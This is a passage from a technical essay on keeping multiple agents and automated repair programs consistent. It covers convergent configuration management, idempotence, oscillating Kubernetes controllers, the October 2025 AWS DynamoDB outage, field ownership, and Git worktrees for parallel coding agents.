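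Most requirements on code and operations are unwritten. The theorems still apply, because merging either preserves an unwritten invariant or breaks it, but nobody can check which. Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis protects only the invariants it is given, and that an incomplete list can allow wrong results. They recommend serializable transactions for anyone who can't supply a full list. For agents, serializable transactions bring back the waiting and repeated work that avoiding coordination was meant to prevent.

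Applying the test also requires knowing which changes are possible, and Bailis and colleagues initially assume that all transactions are known in advance. This assumption doesn't hold for agents, and Khan concludes in his work on S-Bus that methods that set the coordination rules at design time don't suit agents.

Restricting agents to a fixed set of tools would supply part of the missing information. Bailis and colleagues suggest listing the pairs of requirements and operations known to be safe together and treating every other pair as unsafe. A tool that only appends findings could then run without coordination, while one that deletes objects would need it. A general shell command would always count as unsafe. This approach covers only requirements that someone has declared, so a tool that is safe for all of them can still break an undeclared one.

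Even a written requirement may be too complicated to analyse. "All the tests pass" is precise, and software can check it on any version of a program, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary invariant will hold after every merge of arbitrary changes. In practice, a team has to merge the agents' work and test the result, so it finds conflicts only after the work is done, and only those that a test covers.

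Hellerstein sees an opportunity in the renewed interest in formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do, as a step between a plain-language request and an agent's code. The tests could be applied to these specifications. They would help most with lasting requirements, such as a spending limit or unique names. For a rule like the canary's, the agent that creates the dependency would have to record it immediately, and other agents' tools would have to check that record before their next change.

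## Convergent configuration management

Another way to maintain a requirement is to allow violations and then repair them. Configuration management tools do this for the files, settings and software on a group of machines. An engineer describes how each machine should be configured, and a program regularly compares the machine with that description and corrects any differences.

Mark Burgess of Oslo College developed convergent configuration management in the 1990s with a tool called CFEngine. In *Computer Immunology*, Burgess (1998) argued that computers needed more human care than people could keep providing, and proposed imitating the self-healing of living things. Unlike an ordinary setup script, which runs its commands once, CFEngine ran repeatedly on each machine and repaired it only when it differed from its specified state. GNU (2001), the free-software project that distributed the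 tool, wrote that it "always brings your system closer to the configuration you have defined". This property is called convergence, which here means that repeated repair brings a machine to its specified state, not that copies of data become equal. Later tools such as Puppet and Chef work in much the same way, and Kubernetes controllers apply the idea continuously.

The approach suits agents because a repair program can correct a bad state without identifying its cause. In the canary case, a repair program would have corrected the canary on its next run, whichever agent had acted first, but only if somebody had written down the rule that geo-canary must run the same image as geo.

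### Idempotent repairs and fixed points

A repair can be treated as a function f that turns a state x into a new state f(x). It is idempotent if

f(f(x)) = f(x) for every state x.

A fixed point is a state that the repair does not change: f(x) = x. An idempotent repair therefore reaches a fixed point in a single run. Suppose a configuration file must contain the line "limit = 512". A command that appends the line is not idempotent, because every run adds another copy. A command that adds the line only if it is missing is idempotent. A program that does nothing is also idempotent, so for a repair to be useful, its fixed points must also meet the specification.

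Idempotent steps do not always make an idempotent script. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) gives the example of a script that copies a file and then deletes the original. The first run succeeds, and the second fails because there is nothing left to copy.

*On the Algebraic Structure of Convergence* (Couch and Sun, 2003) analyses when such steps can be combined. One condition, statelessness, requires that running step b, then a, then b again leaves the same state as running a and then b. If every pair of steps meets this condition in both orders, and each step is idempotent, any sequence of them is idempotent too.

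An idempotent script can still cause problems. Suppose one step sets a value to 1 and the next sets it to 2. Every run ends at 2, so the script is idempotent, but every run also passes through 1. If the value is the version of a live service, the service may restart twice on each run. *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts* (Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar, 2016) therefore uses a stricter test. Once a script has succeeded, no step may change anything on a later run, even temporarily.

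### The dispute over order

CFEngine's critics doubted that repair alone could make machines alike. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) pointed out that a description usually covers only a small part of a machine. Two servers can match it and still differ in unmanaged files, so a later change may work on one and fail on the other. The tool also runs on the machine it modifies, so a change can affect the tool's own behaviour. Traugott and Brown concluded that the cheapest way to keep two machines identical is to make the same changes in the same order on both. An administrator would start every machine from a known baseline and replay a recorded list of changes.

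Shambaugh and colleagues describe a Puppet script that requires the Go compiler to be present and Perl to be absent, although Go needs Perl on Ubuntu 14.04. The result depends on the order in which Puppet makes the changes. If it removes Perl and then installs Go, the machine ends up with both. If it installs Go first, removing Perl also removes Go, and the machine ends up with neither.

A fixed order would make all the machines alike, but not correct, because no machine can have Go without Perl. It would not make them stable either. Suppose the script always handles Perl first and both packages are already installed. Puppet determines its changes before making any, so the first run removes Perl, which also removes Go, and does not reinstall Go. The second run installs Go, which brings Perl back, so the third run starts from the same state as the first.

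In his later talk *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, Burgess called ordered control a myth and objected that it depends on "the beginning instead of the end". If somebody changes a machine by hand, a replayed list of changes no longer starts from the state it was written for, whereas a convergent tool starts from whatever state the machine is in.

Advocates of convergence and of strict ordering partly agree. Traugott and Brown, who favor strict ordering, accept that convergent tools are much better than ad hoc changes and repair a machine more readily than their own method, which usually requires rebuilding it. They also accept that convergence is enough if all machines start from a known baseline and the changes do not interact. Their case for strict ordering rests on theory and on practical experience, including Traugott's work with some 300 machines. It is most convincing where changes interact,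 and they list two automatic programs working independently on the same machine as one cause of trouble.

### Two policies that never settle

Suppose two repair programs manage the version of one piece of software. Policy A accepts version 1 or 3 and otherwise installs version 1. Policy B accepts version 2 or 3 and otherwise installs version 2.

| Version found | After A runs | After B runs |
|---|---|---|
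| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both repairs are idempotent, and version 3 satisfies both policies. But if the machine starts with version 1, B installs version 2, A reinstalls version 1, and the cycle repeats forever without either program trying version 3. Each program can truthfully report a successful repair every time, even though its repair violates the other's policy.

*A Theory of Closure Operators* (Couch and Chiarini, 2008) explains this by separating the states a repair program accepts from the states it can create. In its example, one program puts a web server's files in `/usr/web` and another puts them under `/opt`. Both would accept `/var/www`, but neither can put the files there. Couch and Chiarini call such a pair consistent but not reachably consistent.

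Testing the two policies together can hide the fault. A script that runs A and then B ends with version 2 if it starts from version 1 or 2, and it leaves version 3 alone. The script is therefore idempotent, even though every run that starts from version 2 installs version 1 and then version 2 again. The stricter test used by Hanappi and colleagues would catch this.

One solution is to change A so that it installs version 3 when it finds version 2. The machine then settles at version 3 unless it starts at version 1 and B never runs, in which case it stays at version 1, which A accepts. More surprisingly, adding a third program, C, can also end the conflict. If C accepts only version 3 and installs it whenever it finds anything else, neither A nor B will change it afterward.

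But C must reject versions 1 and 2. If C accepts versions 1, 2 and 3 and installs version 3 only when it finds something else, such as version 4, it will never act while A and B alternate. This is a counterexample to one of Couch and Chiarini's theorems, which states that a group of repairs will settle if they all accept some common states and one of them always repairs to such a state. The theorem holds for two repairs but can fail for three.

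### When repairs are sure to combine

The simplest safe arrangement is for each program to manage different settings, with no invariant connecting them. One program can keep a memory limit at 512 while another keeps a port number at 8080, and both settings will reach those values whatever order the programs run in.

It is essential that no invariant connects the settings that different programs manage. Suppose geo and geo-canary must run the same image, but one program keeps geo on the repaired image and another keeps geo-canary on the bad one. Both programs immediately reach a fixed point and stay there, but this joint fixed point is incoherent because the images don't match.

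Programs that share settings are safe if their repairs are idempotent and commute, which means that f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) for every x. Let y = f(g(x)) be the state after both have run. Then

f(y) = f(f(g(x))) = f(g(x)) = y, and

g(y) = g(g(f(x))) = g(f(x)) = y.

Neither program changes y, so they agree after one run each. If each program's fixed points meet its goal, y meets both goals. Policies A and B do not commute, because starting from version 1, running A then B gives version 2, while running B then A gives version 1.

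Repairs can converge without commuting, as long as neither breaks a goal the other has already achieved. Hanappi and colleagues call this property preservation, and they proved that a script converges if every pair of its steps has it. This makes testing much easier, because ten steps that may run in any order have 3,628,800 possible orders but only 45 pairs. However, the proof only covers steps that are deterministic and run as a single, uninterrupted action, and an agent's repair may not meet either condition.

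These conditions are much harder to apply to programs that know nothing of one another's goals. Couch and Chiarini suggest treating consistency as a statistical question, in which the evidence depends on how long one has watched the system. An engineer can look for a setting that keeps changing back and forth, though the log of either program alone may show only routine repairs.

### Promises about one's own behaviour

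Burgess later developed promise theory, which describes a system as a set of autonomous parts that can make promises only about their own behaviour. A server can promise to supply a file, for instance, but only the machine receiving it can promise to use it. *Modeling Next Generation Configuration Management Tools* (Burgess and Couch, 2006) relates promises to other theories of configuration.

In these terms, policy A can promise to install version 1 whenever it finds version 2. It can't promise that the machine will stay on version 1, because policy B can change the version too. A's description of the machine therefore doesn't guarantee its future state, which also depends on B promising to leave version 1 in place.

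The same reasoning applies to the canary. Agent B could promise to copy geo's current image, and it did. To promise that the two images would keep matching, it would have needed agent A to promise to announce any change, or it would have had to keep checking geo itself. But an agent usually stops when its task is done, so a program that keeps running has to take over any lasting promise. Promise theory helps identify missing commitments, but it doesn't enforce them.

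### What checkers found in real scripts

In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013) ran about 300 public scripts for the configuration management tool Chef through 3,671 test cases and found that 92, nearly a third, were not idempotent in their test environment. Chef's built-in steps are idempotent by design, but script writers can add their own shell or Ruby code, which they must make safe to repeat. Of 665 public collections of Chef scripts, 364 contained such code.

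Shambaugh and colleagues built Rehearsal, which proves properties of a Puppet script without running it. It translates the script into simple file operations and uses a logic solver to determine whether every permitted order gives the same result. Rehearsal found order-dependent bugs in 6 of 13 scripts, including one that nobody had reported before. Most of the faulty scripts failed to specify that a package must be installed before its configuration file is replaced. The researchers chose scripts without arbitrary shell commands, which Rehearsal can't analyse, so the result is not an error rate for Puppet scripts in general.

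Hanappi and colleagues tested Puppet scripts by running them under different conditions. Their tool detected all the idempotence and convergence faults in a set of scripts with known problems, and found new bugs in a large random sample. They illustrate the kind of fault involved with a script, based on a popular one, that installs the Glassfish application server in four steps:

1. Download an archive, unless Glassfish is already installed.
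2. Unpack the archive.
3. Delete the archive.
4. Install Glassfish from the unpacked files.

The script works if nothing goes wrong, so a normal test would reveal neither of its two problems. If the disk is full and the installation fails, the script has already deleted the archive. The next run downloads it again because Glassfish is still missing, and a later step deletes it again. The first and third steps can keep undoing each other for as long as the installation fails. The script may also get stuck earlier, because the unpacking command asks whether to overwrite the existing files and fails when nobody answers.

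Even scripts written by people were therefore often not idempotent. But a script contains the same commands each time it runs, so engineers can find a fault, fix it once and test the corrected version.

### When an agent writes the repair

If an agent works out each repair from scratch, engineers have no single function f to test for idempotence. The agent may edit a configuration file one time and reinstall the whole package the next. The repair is idempotent only if every set of commands the agent might choose leaves the result of every other set unchanged, and testing one set cannot establish this.

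The specification can still be checked, because the test of a state does not depend on how the state came about. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, a 2026 benchmark, supplies machine-readable statements of intent for tasks in which agents write infrastructure code. Ordinary software can also run such a check before it calls an agent:

g(x) = x if x passes the check; otherwise, g(x) = the state after the agent's repair.

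If the agent's repair passes the check, the next run changes nothing, whatever commands the agent used. The check therefore makes successful repairs safe to repeat. An unsuccessful repair can still leave the machine worse than before, and the check can't detect damage to anything outside the specification.

The check also has to examine the live system. *RIVA* (2026) describes how Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud resources, can report success even when a silent fault has left a server without its intended security settings. An agent that relied on Terraform's report would wrongly conclude that the server was safe.

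Checking each policy separately would not stop A and B from alternating if their agents always chose versions 1 and 2. But an agent can choose any version its policy accepts, and a single choice of version 3, which both policies accept, would end the conflict. If A's agent chose version 3 at random in one repair out of ten, the alternation would end after ten of its repairs on average. So the variability that makes an agent's repairs hard to test can be useful when two policies share an acceptable state. An agent that knew both policies could choose version 3 immediately.

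Variability is a disadvantage when machines must be identical, because an agent given the same instruction on two servers may make different changes. A team could instead have an agent develop the repair on a test machine, save the commands as a script, and run that script on every server. Engineers could then test the script for idempotence in the usual way, although Rehearsal could not analyse any arbitrary shell commands in it.

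*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) includes a replay test for idempotence. After an agent has configured a network correctly, the software runs the agent's commands again and checks that the network still meets its requirements. The replay only tests the saved commands, so it doesn't show what the agent would do if it received the task again. It can also miss temporary disruption. In one of the paper's examples, repeating a correct set of commands briefly makes every interface passive, which may interrupt the connection between two routers before it recovers. The published score combines the replay result with other measures, so it doesn't show how often the commands were idempotent. The models were fairly old, and the best of them, GPT-5, succeeded in only 24 percent of runs.

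*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a database or correcting a drifted scheduler configuration. Each combination had three attempts at each task.

| What the check tested | Checks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The repair worked | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair survived a restart or a fresh application of the configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
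| The agent left no residue or outdated settings | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The middle row is the most relevant to convergence. Some repairs were fragile because the agent had changed the running system without saving the change in its configuration, so a restart could undo it. The three rows cover different sets of tasks, so they do not show the same repairs failing at successive stages. The low figure for cleanup comes from only two tasks, and in one of them agents closed the incident record in 1 of 54 checks. Each agent worked alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents' repairs conflict.

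Agents can also change the specification to match the machine. Suppose an engineer raises a server's memory limit during an emergency but doesn't update the Terraform files. The next Terraform run may put the old limit back. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes NSync, a system built to prevent this. Its agents read the cloud provider's activity logs, infer what the engineer intended, and write the change into the Terraform files.

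In 372 test scenarios across five projects, NSync produced a correct update on the first attempt 80 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for an ordinary Claude agent. At least one of three attempts was correct in 97 percent of cases for NSync and 71 percent for the Claude agent. The first-attempt figure matters more if nobody reviews the update, because a later Terraform run could apply a mistake to the live system.

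Even if NSync's update is correct, Terraform may restore the old memory limit if it runs before NSync has updated the files; if it runs afterward, it keeps the new limit. NSync could also preserve a change that somebody made by accident, since the logs record what changed but not whether anyone wanted it to last. Before running both programs, a team therefore has to decide which changes Terraform should undo and which NSync should keep.

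## Desired-state control loops that share the same objects

Terraform and NSync can undo each other's work because both manage the same cloud resources. In a Kubernetes cluster, many programs called controllers share objects in this way all the time. Each controller repeatedly compares the actual state of certain objects with the desired state, a written description of how they should be, and acts to correct any difference. Engineers call this reconciliation.

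Kubernetes' *Controllers*, a page of the project's documentation, likens a controller to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off to bring a room to a set temperature. Suppose a service should have ten pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, usually one copy of a service. The controller works in a cycle:

1. It reads how many pods exist from the API server, the central interface through which programs read and change the cluster's objects.
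2. It compares that number with ten.
3. It creates the missing pods or removes the extra ones.
4. It starts again from the first step.

### Why controllers act on states instead of events

A simpler program might start a new pod whenever it received a message that one had crashed. But a lost message would leave the service one pod short indefinitely, and a duplicate message would leave it with one pod too many.

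*Decoupling Adaptive Control in TeaStore* (Truyen, 2025) contrasts this event-based design with the level-based design of Kubernetes, in which controllers inspect the current state. A level-based controller that misses four crash messages still finds six pods instead of ten on its next cycle. It can also resume after its own crashes, because the cluster's state shows what remains to be done.

This works only if the comparison covers everything the controller is responsible for. *Anvil*, by Sun, Ma and colleagues, describes a controller that had to create a network service, then a configuration object, then the application itself. Its code checked only whether the network service existed. If the controller crashed just after creating the service, every later cycle found the service and skipped the configuration object, which was never created. Such faults are not rare. *Automatic Reliability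 Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) describes a testing tool that found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers by disturbing each controller's view of the cluster.

### What the loop promises

Sun and colleagues state precisely what a correct controller guarantees. For every description d of a desired state,

always ( always desire(d) ⇒ eventually always match(d) ).

Here desire(d) means that d is the current description, and match(d) means that the cluster fits it. If the description stops changing, the cluster will eventually match it and keep matching it. The formula sets no deadline and guarantees nothing while the description keeps changing.

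Sun and colleagues proved this property for three working controllers, but the proofs rely on assumptions about the rest of the cluster. Crashes and failed requests may happen any number of times but must eventually stop, and so must interference from other controllers. A built-in Kubernetes controller keeps writing status reports into some of the same objects, and could in principle win every race to update them. The proofs therefore assume that it pauses until the other controller has made its change. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), which describes a faster way for controllers to pass messages, also assumes that all the controllers are connected often enough and for long enough to complete a full round.

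The documentation says that a cluster may never reach a stable state, and that this doesn't matter as long as the controllers are running and can make useful changes. That is reasonable when the controllers are responding to crashed machines or new requests, but less reassuring when each controller's repair creates a problem that another has to correct.

### Two controllers and one count

Suppose the target is 10 pods, the actual number is 4, and two controllers manage the count. Both read 4 and each adds 6, which gives 16. Both then read 16 and each removes 6, which gives 4 again. Either controller alone would have reached the target in one step.

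More generally, suppose n controllers read the count x at the same time and each corrects a share k of the gap to the target T. The next count is

x′ = x + nk(T − x), so T − x′ = (1 − nk)(T − x).

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − nk. The error shrinks to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so nk must lie between 0 and 2.

| Controllers (n) | Share corrected (k) | Error multiplied by | Count in successive rounds |
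|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4, 10, 10, 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 4, 10, 10, 10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 4, 13, 8.5, 10.75 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 4, 16, 4, 16 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 4, 22, 0, 30 |

In the last row, the formula gives −14 for the third count, but the number of pods can't fall below zero. The count then swings between 0 and 30 indefinitely.

The worst case is when both controllers read at the same moment. If one finishes before the other reads, the second finds 10 pods and does nothing. Corrections cause trouble when they add up, as when each controller creates six new pods. Idempotent writes do no harm, as when both controllers set a number to 10.

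Outdated readings make this worse. If every controller acts on a count that is one round old, nk must lie between 0 and 1 for the error to die out. With this delay, even a single controller that corrects the whole gap overshoots, and the count repeats the cycle 4, 10, 16, 16, 10, 4.

Kubernetes controllers are exposed to this problem because they work from a local copy of the cluster's state, which can be out of date. As of version 1.36, four built-in controllers skip a cycle if their copy is older than their own last write (Kubernetes, 2026). This keeps a controller from repeating its own corrections, but it doesn't detect corrections that another controller has just made.

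### A loop that no timing would prevent

Controllers can also work toward different goals. Liu, Lim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Kivi* that Kubernetes controllers share their state but have "no agreed-upon notion of a globally desired goal state". They collected 16 reported failures that arose from interactions within controllers, between controllers, or between controllers and outside events such as maintenance.

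In one of these, ten pods ran on five machines of two kinds. The scheduler, which assigns pods to machines, had two rules: the number of pods could differ by at most one between any two machines, and by at most one between the two kinds. The two rules can't both hold. The first requires exactly two pods on each machine, and five machines can't be split into two equal groups, so one kind has at least two more pods than the other.

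The scheduler treated the rules as preferences and placed the pods anyway. But the descheduler, a controller that evicts badly placed pods, enforced the same rules strictly. It evicted some pods, the deployment controller created replacements to restore the count to ten, and the scheduler placed those just as unevenly as before, so the cycle repeated endlessly. Running the three controllers one at a time with up-to-date readings would not have helped, because none of them acted on outdated information.

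Kivi is a tool that searches for such failures by exploring every order in which a simplified model of the controllers can act. The researchers tested it on eight of the cases, four of which involved endless cycles. Three machines and six pods were enough to reproduce any of the eight, and one eviction loop needed only one machine and one pod. A 2023 draft of *Kivi* reports that the researchers also reproduced seven of the eight on a real Kubernetes cluster, leaving out one that involved an operating-system crash.

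The small sizes suggest that the settings are usually the cause, so a team could look for such loops before deploying anything large. But eight cases chosen from known failures can't show how common the loops are, and the tool could miss a failure that appears only at scale. Kivi also traced the eviction loop to a flaw in the descheduler, which checked each evenness rule separately and so didn't detect that the two were incompatible.

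### The AWS outage of October 2025

A much larger failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when Amazon Web Services customers lost access to DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintained DynamoDB's DNS records, which other computers use to look up the network addresses for a name.

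A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied the plans. They ran independently in separate data-centre zones so that one could fail without stopping the others. The plan numbers below are illustrative.

1. The first Enactor picked up plan 1 and checked that it was newer than the plan already in place. It made this check once, at the start.
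2. Unusual delays forced it to retry its updates at several addresses.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took the latest, plan 9, and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced plan 9 with plan 1. Its check from step 1 was long out of date.
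6. The clean-up deleted plan 1 because it was so old, although it was now the live plan. The regional address was left with no machines behind it.

The loss of the active plan left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply a new one, so engineers had to correct it by hand. They identified the DNS records as the cause after 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 a.m. The resulting problems with launching new virtual servers lasted until the following afternoon.

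None of these programs was an AI agent, and the outage is not evidence of how language models behave. It is relevant to agents because they also have an interval between a check and the write that depends on it. An Enactor normally finished quickly, so its check had little time to go out of date, but this interval is routinely long for an agent.

AWS already wrapped each write in a transaction, which ensured that no address received a mixture of two plans, but this was not enough either. Each update was sound in isolation, and deleting old plans is routine. The failed recovery also shows how a repair loop can fall short of the level-based ideal, since the Enactors could repair many states but not the one their own actions had produced.

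### Checking the version at the moment of writing

The first Enactor's late write would have failed under a simple rule:

apply plan p only if p > number of the plan now in place.

The comparison and the write must be a single step, or another update could happen between them. The clean-up would need a similar rule against deleting a plan in use. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and said it would fix the race before turning it back on, but did not say how.

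Kubernetes offers such a check for every object, much as STORM does for files. The API server rejects an update that includes an old version number. If two controllers try to raise a stored count from 4 to 10, the server rejects the second update. The second controller then reads the count again, finds that it is already 10, and makes no change.

The check covers only the object being written. If each controller creates six new pods, the pods have no earlier version to compare, and the total still reaches 16. Version checks also can't stop controllers with different targets from repeatedly overwriting each other, because each controller can read the latest version, write its own target and pass the check every time.

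*Garen* (2026) extends the protection from one object to a whole reconciliation, so that all of a controller's changes take effect together or not at all. The work began with 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers, many of them unresolved. Maintainers had often rejected proposed fixes because they would break existing software or slow it down. In one example from FriendliAI (2026), the company behind Garen, a scheduler failed to place a job because it was still using an old configuration. Garen resolved 18 of the open bugs without manual changes to the controllers' code and added less than 3 percent to response times. It deals with outdated and half-finished changes, so it presumably would not stop a loop like the descheduler's, where each eviction is complete and up to date.

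### Assigning fields and objects to owners

Another remedy is to decide in advance who may change what. Strimzi (2026), a project whose software runs the Kafka messaging system on Kubernetes, describes a case without such a rule, in which a second program modified every resource in the cluster, including Strimzi's. Strimzi's controller restored its own version after each modification, which prompted the other program to modify the resource again.

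Strimzi adopted server-side apply, a Kubernetes feature that records an owner for each field of an object. A program submits only the fields it needs to set, along with a name that identifies it as their manager. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains that the API server rejects a change to a field that belongs to a different manager. The program can then force the change and take over the field, drop its claim, or accept the existing value and become a joint owner.

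This would stop many accidental overwrites, but it is weaker than it sounds:

- Only "apply" requests meet the refusal. An ordinary update changes the field regardless and takes over its ownership.
- The documentation strongly recommends that controllers always force their changes on objects they own, since they may have no way to resolve a conflict. Two controllers that both follow this advice for the same object would go on overwriting each other.
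- An apply request doesn't have to cite a version, so an owner can write an outdated value to its own field.
- Ownership doesn't protect an invariant that spans several fields or objects, such as the match between geo and its canary.

By default, the standard command-line tool, kubectl, identifies every user as "kubectl", so two agents that keep this setting count as one manager, and the API server would detect no conflict between them. It could also delete fields, because a manager gives up any field that it applied earlier but leaves out of a later request. If one agent applies a memory limit of 512 to a shared configuration object, and another then applies only a port number under the same manager name, the second request removes the memory limit. Giving each agent its own manager name avoids this.

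Transferring ownership of a field also takes care. Suppose a user has set a service to three pods and then turns on automatic scaling. If the user deletes the number from the configuration before the autoscaler has claimed the field, Kubernetes resets the field to its default of one, and the service loses two pods. The transfer is safe if the new owner claims the field before the old one gives it up.

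A stricter arrangement assigns each whole object to one controller. *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers* (2026) divides objects among several copies of the same controller, and each copy checks before every reconciliation that the object is still assigned to it. This removes duplicate corrections by making n equal to 1. A check at the start suits a cycle that lasts a fraction of a second. But an agent that confirmed its ownership once and then worked for five minutes could, like the first Enactor, act on an outdated check if somebody reassigned the object in the meantime.

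### Smaller and slower corrections

Where several controllers must act on the same quantity, each can correct a smaller fraction of the gap per round, which engineers call damping. If each corrects a fifth of the gap (k = 0.2), up to nine controllers can act at once and the error still shrinks toward zero. Damping slows the correction, however, and a single controller with k = 0.2 would need 12 rounds to bring an error of 6 below one half.

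A rate limit instead caps the size of each correction, which keeps the swings small but may not end them. Suppose two controllers can each change the count by at most one per round. If the count starts at 4, it climbs to 6, 8 and then 10, where it stops. But if it starts at 5, it climbs to 7, 9 and then 11, and after that it alternates between 9 and 11.

Controllers can also wait for a fault to persist before acting. Truyen sketches one that switches a web shop to a low-power mode only after three memory failures within a set interval, so that a brief spike doesn't make the shop switch back and forth between modes. Waiting might also have helped with some load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, during the AWS outage. Their health checks alternated between failing and passing because new servers had joined before their network settings arrived. The software kept removing working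 equipment and putting it back, and the extra load slowed the checks further. Engineers eventually disabled the automatic removal, and AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way.

Damping does little to reconcile incompatible goals. Suppose one controller has a target of 10 pods, another has a target of 18, and each corrects half of its gap every round. The count settles at 14, where one controller removes two pods each round and the other adds two. The system looks stable from outside, but neither controller reaches its target and pods keep stopping and starting.

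### AI agents as controllers

Researchers were treating control loops as conflicting agents before language models took on control work. In *Interaction and Conflict Management in AI-assisted Operational Control Loops in 6G*, Parsaeefard, Habibi and Leon Garcia (2021) describe an energy-saving loop that switches off a computing site while a load-balancing loop switches it on. They propose ranking the loops by priority, which determines which loop controls the resource, but the losing loop must also stop trying to change it.

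Two of the same researchers later built a system in which a language model can choose the repair. Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, aim to keep the response times of services on Kubernetes within agreed limits. Software assembles a short report on a slowdown, including recent changes and the services involved. A planner, which may be a set of fixed rules or a language model, then proposes exactly one action from a menu of four:

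- add one pod;
- raise a service's processor allowance by a tenth of a core;
- evict one pod;
- roll back a recent change of image.

The planner can't change the cluster. Fixed checks, including size limits, protected targets and a cap on simultaneous repairs, determine whether the proposal may go ahead. For the first two actions, the system also saves the previous settings and restores them if the pods' condition worsens.

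In the main test, the researchers released a faulty image. When the fault used a lot of processor time, Kubernetes' standard autoscaler ran five copies of it. When the fault only added delay, the autoscaler never reacted, and the service handled 183 of 400 requests a second. ARBITER rolled the image back in all ten runs and kept the service at about 400. The planner in these runs was the set of fixed rules, so the result supports the design of the reports and the menu more than the use of an agent.

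The language models did well on the narrower task of choosing an action. In a live test where a slowdown appeared in one service but came from another, Claude Sonnet picked the right service in all five runs, as the rules did. Three Claude models also agreed with the rules on ten recorded faults. The checks rejected all 11 deliberately bad proposals and one of 78 recorded model responses, a request for three extra pods.

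In the oscillation formula, the size limits keep k small and the cap on simultaneous repairs keeps n small. But the cap counts only repairs that go through ARBITER, and other controllers act on the same services. In one test, ARBITER ran alongside the autoscaler and moved a pod away from an overloaded machine. It completed the move in all five runs, but the service handled 561 requests a second, compared with 620 under the autoscaler alone. Five runs under heavy load don't establish that the two interfered with each other, and Habibi and Leon-Garcia claim no speed advantage in this test. They did not evaluate planning by several agents, so whether a group would settle is untested.

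Agents that exchange text can loop even when they have no numerical target. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns of "reactive loops" among agents that share a store of findings. One agent writes a finding, a second writes a follow-up, the first responds to that, and they keep using tokens without getting closer to an answer. According to Anthropic, locks, version checks and dividing up the work can prevent duplicate work and conflicts between simultaneous writes, but not reactive loops. Each reply is a valid write by an agent whose view is up to date.

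Team size matters here much as it does for controllers. Suppose each message prompts r further messages on average. One finding leads to 1 + r + r² + … messages, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. If five agents each answer a fifth of what the others write, r is 0.8 and a finding produces five messages on average. A sixth agent that replies at the same rate raises r to 1, and the average no longer has a limit.

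Anthropic recommends building in a stopping condition from the start: a time budget, a set number of cycles without new findings, or one agent that decides when the answer is good enough. This is a developer's practical advice, given without measurements. A time budget ends the discussion regardless of its state, and a run of cycles without new findings shows only that the agents have stopped adding them, not that the findings fit together. One-way notices stopped agents from repeatedly halving each other's values, but they are harder to use when agents are supposed to build on each other's replies.

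It may often be better for an agent to write the desired state and leave the repairs to an ordinary controller. In the canary case, agent B could have recorded the rule that the images must match, if somebody had written a controller to enforce it. The controller's guarantee then depends on the agents leaving the desired state unchanged for long enough. If two agents keep rewriting it, the controller will carry out each version in turn.

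## Separate copies, merging and undoing

Unlike controllers, which have to act on one live system, coding agents can work on copies. Teams that run several agents usually give each one a working copy of the project and combine the results later. Most use Git, which stores a project's history as a series of saved versions, or commits. A branch is a line of commits that can grow separately, and a worktree is a folder holding the files of one branch. An agent with its own worktree can edit, run and break its files without changing the other agents' files. A merge combines two branches.

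Sharing one folder causes trouble even if the agents never edit the same file. Each folder has a single index, a list of changes waiting for the next commit. The command `git add` puts a file on the list, and `git commit` saves everything on it. If agent B adds a file between agent A's two commands, A's commit will include B's file.

In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, Mikhalev (2026) measured this with two scripts that each kept adding and committing new files in its own subfolder.

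| In one shared folder | No pause between add and commit | Pause of 200 milliseconds | No pause, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits with the other script's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
| Files missing from every commit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When each script had its own worktree, every attempt succeeded and no commit contained the wrong file. Most of the files misplaced in the shared worktree were not lost, but anyone who later rejected A's commit would also have discarded B's work. An agent that runs the two commands as separate tool calls would probably pause between them for seconds rather than 200 milliseconds. But agents commit far less often than these scripts did, so the rates don't carry over to agents.

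### What a merge compares

To merge two branches, Git finds the last commit they have in common, called the base, and compares each branch with it. If only one branch changed a group of lines, Git takes that change. If both made the same change, Git takes it once. If they changed the lines differently, Git reports a conflict for somebody else to resolve.

This rule works on text, so it misses conflicts between edits in different places. In Yang and colleagues' renaming example, agent A writes a program that imports the function `f_A` while agent B renames that function.

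| File | Base | A's branch | B's branch | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `utils.py` | Defines `f_A` | Defines `f_A` | Defines `func_A` | Defines `func_A` |
| `main.py` | Doesn't use it | Imports `f_A` | Doesn't use it | Imports `f_A` |

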